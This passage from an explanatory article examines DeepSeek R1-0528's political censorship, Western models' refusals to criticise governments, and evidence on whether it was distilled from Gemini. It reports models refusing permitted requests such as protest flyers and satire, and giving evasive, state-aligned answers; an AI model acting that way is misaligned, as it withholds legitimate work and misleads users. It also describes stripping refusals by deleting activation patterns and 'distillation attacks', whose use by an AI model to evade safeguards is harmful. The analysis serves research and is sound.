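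Colville's explanation is that DeepSeek's success drew official attention. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day the original R1 came out, and attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in February. By the end of February, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's model for their services. In March the company updated V3, and the new version was more evasive than the old one in SpeechMap's data. These events are on record, but Colville is inferring, reasonably, that officials asked for tighter control or that DeepSeek tightened it in anticipation.

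It could also have been partly an accident. SpeechMap points out that reinforcement learning for reasoning can change a model's other behaviour if the developer doesn't monitor it. Its example is xAI's Grok 4.20, which completed 98.2 per cent of requests when it reasoned first and 62.6 per cent when it didn't. R1-0528 had received a lot of extra training of this kind. But the updated V3, which is not a reasoning model, had also become more evasive. It is also hard to see how training on mathematics would teach a model to repeat the foreign ministry's phrases, and to do so mainly in Chinese.

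Other companies' models also show some of the gap between the languages. *Model Audit* tested nine commercial models on 828 political prompts in English and Chinese. All nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Chinese text contains a lot of state media, which models learn from in pretraining. But R1-0528 had the same pretraining as the original R1, so pretraining cannot explain the fall from 15 complete answers to one. Deliberate training on approved answers in Chinese fits the evidence best, although nobody outside DeepSeek has seen the training data.

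### Modified versions and later models

Several developers have altered DeepSeek's weights to remove the restrictions. The best-known attempt, R1 1776 from the search company Perplexity, used the original R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity's experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and the company collected 40,000 prompts about them and trained the model further on curated answers. The retrained model responded more freely.

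Distillation can also remove restrictions. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that acknowledged "internment-type facilities".

A cruder method finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and deletes it. The model then stops refusing, but according to JadeGate's *What Chinese LLMs Censor (And What They Don't)*, it may keep an official slant. This limitation matters for R1-0528 because in Chinese it usually answered evasively rather than refusing.

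DeepSeek's next model, V3.1, seems to have been milder. In CAISI's September test, its answers agreed with 5 per cent of the misleading talking points in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models, TechRepublic reports. CAISI had already tested V3.1 when it called R1-0528 the most censored. Later evidence is patchy. JadeGate, a blog, reports that V3.2 refused 92 per cent of the prompts in a test called ChinaBench and fully answered none. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro contained no censorship score. In the *Cross-National Audit*, a companion to *Model Audit*, V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of political prompts about various countries, compared with 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. These tests use different questions, so their results do not form a trend, but DeepSeek's models clearly remained censored.

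### Western models and criticism of governments

Some models from outside China are also reluctant to criticise authoritarian governments. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published in July by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on content, tested ten models from six companies. The Board asked each model in English for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board sent the requests from Australia and turned off the cloud providers' filters. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones.

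| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's models were unremarkable by this measure. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump that the Board requested and refused all five against Xi Jinping. The Board could not determine the cause, and it warns that the reasons models give for refusing are unreliable. Many of the refusals mentioned the danger to protesters and may reflect caution about safety more than deference to a government.

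In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, which CEIAS summarises, Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of 145 sensitive political questions, while Western models refused at most 3 per cent.

DeepSeek's models also stood out when the Oversight Board asked for opinions. Whenever they gave a view on whether people should protest against Chinese government bodies, the answer was no. The great majority of R1's answers about China's leaders were favourable, but only 2 per cent of those about Turkey's leaders were.

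## Whether it was trained on Gemini's outputs

On 29 May 2025, a day after the release, the developer Sam Paech suggested that DeepSeek had probably switched from training on text written by OpenAI's models to training on text written by Google's Gemini models, which would mean it had distilled both companies' models. Paech maintains EQ-Bench, a set of writing tests for language models, and based his suggestion on the words that R1-0528 overuses in fiction.

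### How Paech's method works

Paech calls overused words and phrases "slop". The method, which Paech, in *Slop Forensics Toolkit*, describes and shares as free software, has four steps.

1. Each model writes a large number of stories.
2. The software counts single words and two- and three-word phrases, leaves out common words such as "the", and lists the ones that the model overuses.
3. Each model's list becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every phrase that is on the list and a 0 for every phrase that isn't.
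4. PHYLIP, a program that biologists use to compare DNA or protein sequences, arranges the models in a family tree.

PHYLIP treats each phrase as an inherited trait and looks for the tree that requires the fewest changes:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \sum_j m_j(T)$$

Here *T* is a possible tree, and *m* is the smallest number of times that phrase *j* must appear or disappear along its branches. Suppose models A and B overuse a phrase and models C and D don't. A tree that pairs A with B needs one change to explain this, and a tree that pairs A with C needs two. Across hundreds of phrases, models that overuse many of the same ones end up close together.

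Only phrases that several models share and several others lack affect the result. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, found "flickered" among the most overused words of 66 out of 67 models. Any tree needs just one change to account for the exception, so the word is no evidence for one tree over another.

In Paech's trees, DeepSeek's model moved from near OpenAI's models to near Google's. Breunig (2025) published the trees the next day in *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* and called the switch dramatic.

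There is some reason to trust such groupings, because Paech and colleagues report that models from the same family tend to cluster together, which matches relationships that are already public. But members of a family usually share a developer and much of their training data, and recognising them is easier than recognising a teacher model from another company. The groupings can also mislead. When the researchers retrained Google's open model Gemma 3 to avoid its overused phrases, it clustered closer to human authors than any other model they tested, although it was still a Gemma model. (This test used a slightly different grouping procedure, based on how high each phrase ranks.) The trees show which models write similarly, and training on another model's outputs is only one possible cause.

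### The reasoning traces

Xlr8harder thought R1-0528's reasoning traces resembled Gemini's, and several users whose reactions Zvi collected had a similar impression of the model. Xjdr noticed a "distinctly gemini 2.5 pro 0325 flavor" and preferred the original R1's style, which was more like OpenAI's o1. Gallabytes described a shift from output like GPT-4o's to output like Gemini's. Teortaxes found the new traces "totally different in manner" from the old ones.

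A user called Cabinet disagreed, and thought that many of the outputs "smell like 4o", especially on DeepSeek's own website. All of these people knew which model they were reading, and none reported a blind comparison, in which readers try to match unlabelled traces to models. Their impressions are some evidence because they use these models constantly, but people who have just heard that a model sounds like Gemini may well start to think so themselves.

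DeepSeek could have copied Gemini's traces only while Google was showing them. Teortaxes considered the claim sound "since Gemini traces were open". The "0325" in xjdr's description refers to the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025, nine weeks before R1-0528 came out. By 4 June, according to *Researchers suspect DeepSeek cloned Gemini data* (Gülen, 2025), Google had begun to show summaries instead of full traces in AI Studio, its developer platform. DeepSeek therefore had an opportunity to copy the full traces, though perhaps a short one.

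DeepSeek also had a reason to switch from OpenAI's models to Gemini. OpenAI never showed o1's original reasoning traces, and in April 2025 it began to require identity checks from organisations that wanted its most advanced models. China is not on the list of eligible countries. One commentator in Zvi's collection concluded that OpenAI's efforts to stop distillation had worked.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed about its data

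DeepSeek's published statements on synthetic data are about V3 and the original R1. It denied that the original R1 was a product of distillation, as Zvi recounts. It attributed R1-0528's improvements only to extra computation and better algorithms.

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with more detail about the earlier models. DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the supplement, DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek adds that it did not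 intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining.

The statement is little evidence for or against Paech's claim, because it covers the pretraining of a model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and mentions only OpenAI. R1-0528's new behaviour came from post-training in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also reproduces a passage in which DeepSeek discloses that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under contract. Those suppliers could have used AI to write the data.

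### Other ways to sound like Gemini

If DeepSeek trained directly on Gemini's outputs, its model should have changed abruptly between January and May, towards a version of Gemini that was available at the time. Paech and xjdr described such a change. But Paech's evidence comes from stories and xlr8harder's from reasoning traces, and a model is unlikely to learn Gemini's favourite phrases for fiction from its solutions to mathematics problems. If both observations are right, either DeepSeek trained on a broad mixture of Gemini's writing or the model carried habits over from one kind of text to another.

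AI-written text from the web is a weaker explanation. The original R1 and R1-0528 share V3-Base, so anything V3-Base picked up from the web should have affected both. V3-Base also predates the March 2025 version of Gemini. DeepSeek could have collected newer web pages for post-training, but then the style of ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, would probably dominate. Full Gemini traces are also unlikely to have been common on web pages.

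Gemini's text could also have reached DeepSeek indirectly. A supplier might have used Gemini to write a dataset, or DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of another model that had learned from Gemini. Either route would produce almost the same results as direct training, perhaps with some added resemblance to the intermediary. The style of R1-0528 is therefore poor evidence of whether DeepSeek used Gemini directly, which is what matters if the accusation is that it broke Google's terms.

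Finally, companies that train their models in similar ways may end up with similar models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards checking and backtracking at any company. Breunig pointed out that models were converging, with the once distinctive name "Elara" now turning up in fantasy stories by all of them. Convergence could explain why Cabinet was reminded of GPT-4o. But it would make R1-0528 more like leading models in general, so it doesn't explain as well why the model would move away from OpenAI's models and towards Google's.

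How much different models converge is disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined earlier research that found different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. That research treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and used answers to unrelated prompts as the comparison. But 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also scored above 0.8. The models' actual answers exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so the shared prompt did not explain all the similarity. Comparing two reasoning traces on the same geometry problem presents the same difficulty, because much of the resemblance comes from the problem.

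### How often resemblance misleads

Researchers can test whether resemblance identifies a model's teacher by distilling models themselves, since they then know the right answer. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five different teachers and tried to identify the teacher from the student's writing. Similarity of wording did barely better than chance, scoring about 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

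Grammatical habits, such as a preference for certain sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives, worked better. A classifier that used them was right about 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. One that used words and short phrases, which is closer to Paech's method, was right 44 to 68 per cent of the time. Phrases therefore carry some information about a model's teacher, but in these tests the classifier using them often chose the wrong one. Both classifiers also had the advantage of choosing among five candidates that always included the true teacher. Paech's tree may not include the true teacher, but it still places every model next to another one.

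In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), Rawat, Chen and colleagues found a much more reliable method for models that have an earlier version. They tested it on 19 student models, with four candidate teachers for each. The table shows how often three of their methods identified the right teacher.

| Method | Teacher: Llama 3.3 70B | Teacher: Qwen3-8B | Teacher: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
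| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Shared phrases | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Shared phrases, compared with the earlier version | 88% | 67% | 17% |
| Predictability, compared with the earlier version | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shared phrases identified one teacher every time but never identified another, and an outsider would not know which case applied. Comparing the student with its earlier version helped with the two harder teachers. It helped even more with real models that had learned from the original R1, where it raised the success rate of shared phrases from 33 to 100 per cent. This is a point in Paech's favour, because the claim was that DeepSeek's model had moved towards Gemini between two versions, which is better evidence than a resemblance in R1-0528 alone.

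The most successful method uses the probabilities inside the model. Applied to R1-0528, it would give each piece of text *y* from a candidate teacher the score

$$f(y) = \ell_{\text{original R1}}(y) - \ell_{\text{R1-0528}}(y)$$

where *ℓ* measures how surprising a model finds the text, averaged over its tokens (the negative log-probability). A high score means that the text became more predictable to DeepSeek's model between January and May. The tester would repeat this with text from Gemini, o1, Claude and others, and see which teacher scored highest.

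Rawat and colleagues did not include R1-0528 or Gemini in their study. Their test would suit R1-0528 well, because its predecessor has the same base model and both have open weights. Gemini would be harder to test as the possible teacher. When the researchers used only the original R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, their success rate in identifying it as the teacher fell from 100 per cent to zero. A proper test of R1-0528 would therefore need full Gemini traces saved before Google switched to summaries.

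The method can also identify the wrong model as the teacher. In one experiment, the researchers left out the true teacher both when setting the threshold for a positive result and when listing the candidates. The test then attributed 5 of the 19 students to another model. When they set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, there were no false attributions.

They did apply the method to the original R1, which bears on the part of Paech's claim about OpenAI. Among the candidate teachers, o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. Because o1 and o3 write unusually many special characters, a second test measured how much harder o1's text became for a model to predict when the researchers replaced those characters with plain codes. The increase was 0.06 to 0.07 for four student models they had trained on o1's outputs, at most 0.04 for models they did not expect to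 have learned from o1, and 0.94 for R1.

That is about thirteen times as large as in models that definitely learned from o1, which makes it look less like a reliable detection. This may be partly because the researchers had to use a much smaller and older DeepSeek model as the "earlier version" for comparison. They describe the result as preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

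*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes another tracing method, which could identify the teacher of DeepSeek's distilled models "to some extent". One of the models it examined was the 8-billion-parameter student of R1-0528. DeepSeek had already named R1-0528 as that model's teacher, and the result does not show where R1-0528's own habits came from.

### Accusations from other companies

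AI companies have better evidence than stylistic resemblance, because they can search their own records for suspicious accounts and patterns of requests. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek more than once of training on its models' outputs. Suspicion began in December 2024, when developers noticed that V3 often called itself ChatGPT. Gülen recounts the accusations from early 2025, and Rawat and colleagues cite 2026 reports by Reuters, NBC News and Anthropic.

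| Source of the accusation | What it alleged or reported | Whose models | Does it bear on Gemini and R1-0528? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2025 | Evidence linking DeepSeek to distillation | OpenAI's | No, it came before R1-0528 |
| Microsoft, about late 2024 | Large amounts of data leaving through developer accounts that OpenAI suspects were linked to DeepSeek | OpenAI's | No, for the same reason |
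| OpenAI, February 2026 | A memo alleging that DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling American models | American models in general | Possibly, but Reuters's headline names neither |
| Google, 2026 | An attempt to clone Gemini with more than 100,000 prompts | Google's | It concerns Gemini, but NBC News's headline blames only "attackers" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | An account of how it detects and prevents "distillation attacks" | Anthropic's | No |

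The OpenAI accusations make it more plausible that DeepSeek would use a competitor's outputs, and they fit Paech's suggestion that it trained on OpenAI's outputs before switching to Gemini's. They are not evidence of the switch itself. A statement from Google about R1-0528 would be much stronger evidence, since Google could check whether accounts linked to DeepSeek had requested large numbers of Gemini traces in the spring of 2025.

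### What it would mean for DeepSeek's abilities

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the non-profit institute Ai2, thought it would make sense for DeepSeek to train on Gemini's outputs. According to Gülen, Lambert reasoned that DeepSeek had plenty of money but too few chips. Paying to generate training data with another company's model effectively buys DeepSeek extra computing power, because the model runs on that company's chips.

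People who accept that the distillation happened disagree about how much it matters. Zvi argues that it doesn't make the model any less capable but lowers the estimate of what DeepSeek could do alone. A company that learns from its competitors' outputs might release models only four to eight months behind theirs and still be more than a year behind in its ability to advance the frontier. Gallabytes agreed that the more DeepSeek depends on distillation, the less it should count as a frontier developer.

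Fraser Paine, another commentator, saw it as an ordinary way to save money. Large companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars generating data, and copying from existing models is a cheap way to catch up. A company that does so can still be original elsewhere, such as in making training more efficient. Teortaxes thought that distillation probably explained "some but not all" of the improvement, and that it was reasonable to be disappointed in DeepSeek but not to despair.

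The disagreement depends on how much of R1-0528's ability came from Gemini, and the model's style is a poor guide to the amount. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, a small student model's teacher could be identified after only 32 training examples. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek did not need Gemini to make a model reason. Gemini's traces may have made the reasoning tidier and more efficient, as Teortaxes thought, or they may have contributed much more. Only DeepSeek could find out, by repeating the post-training without the Gemini data and comparing the two models.
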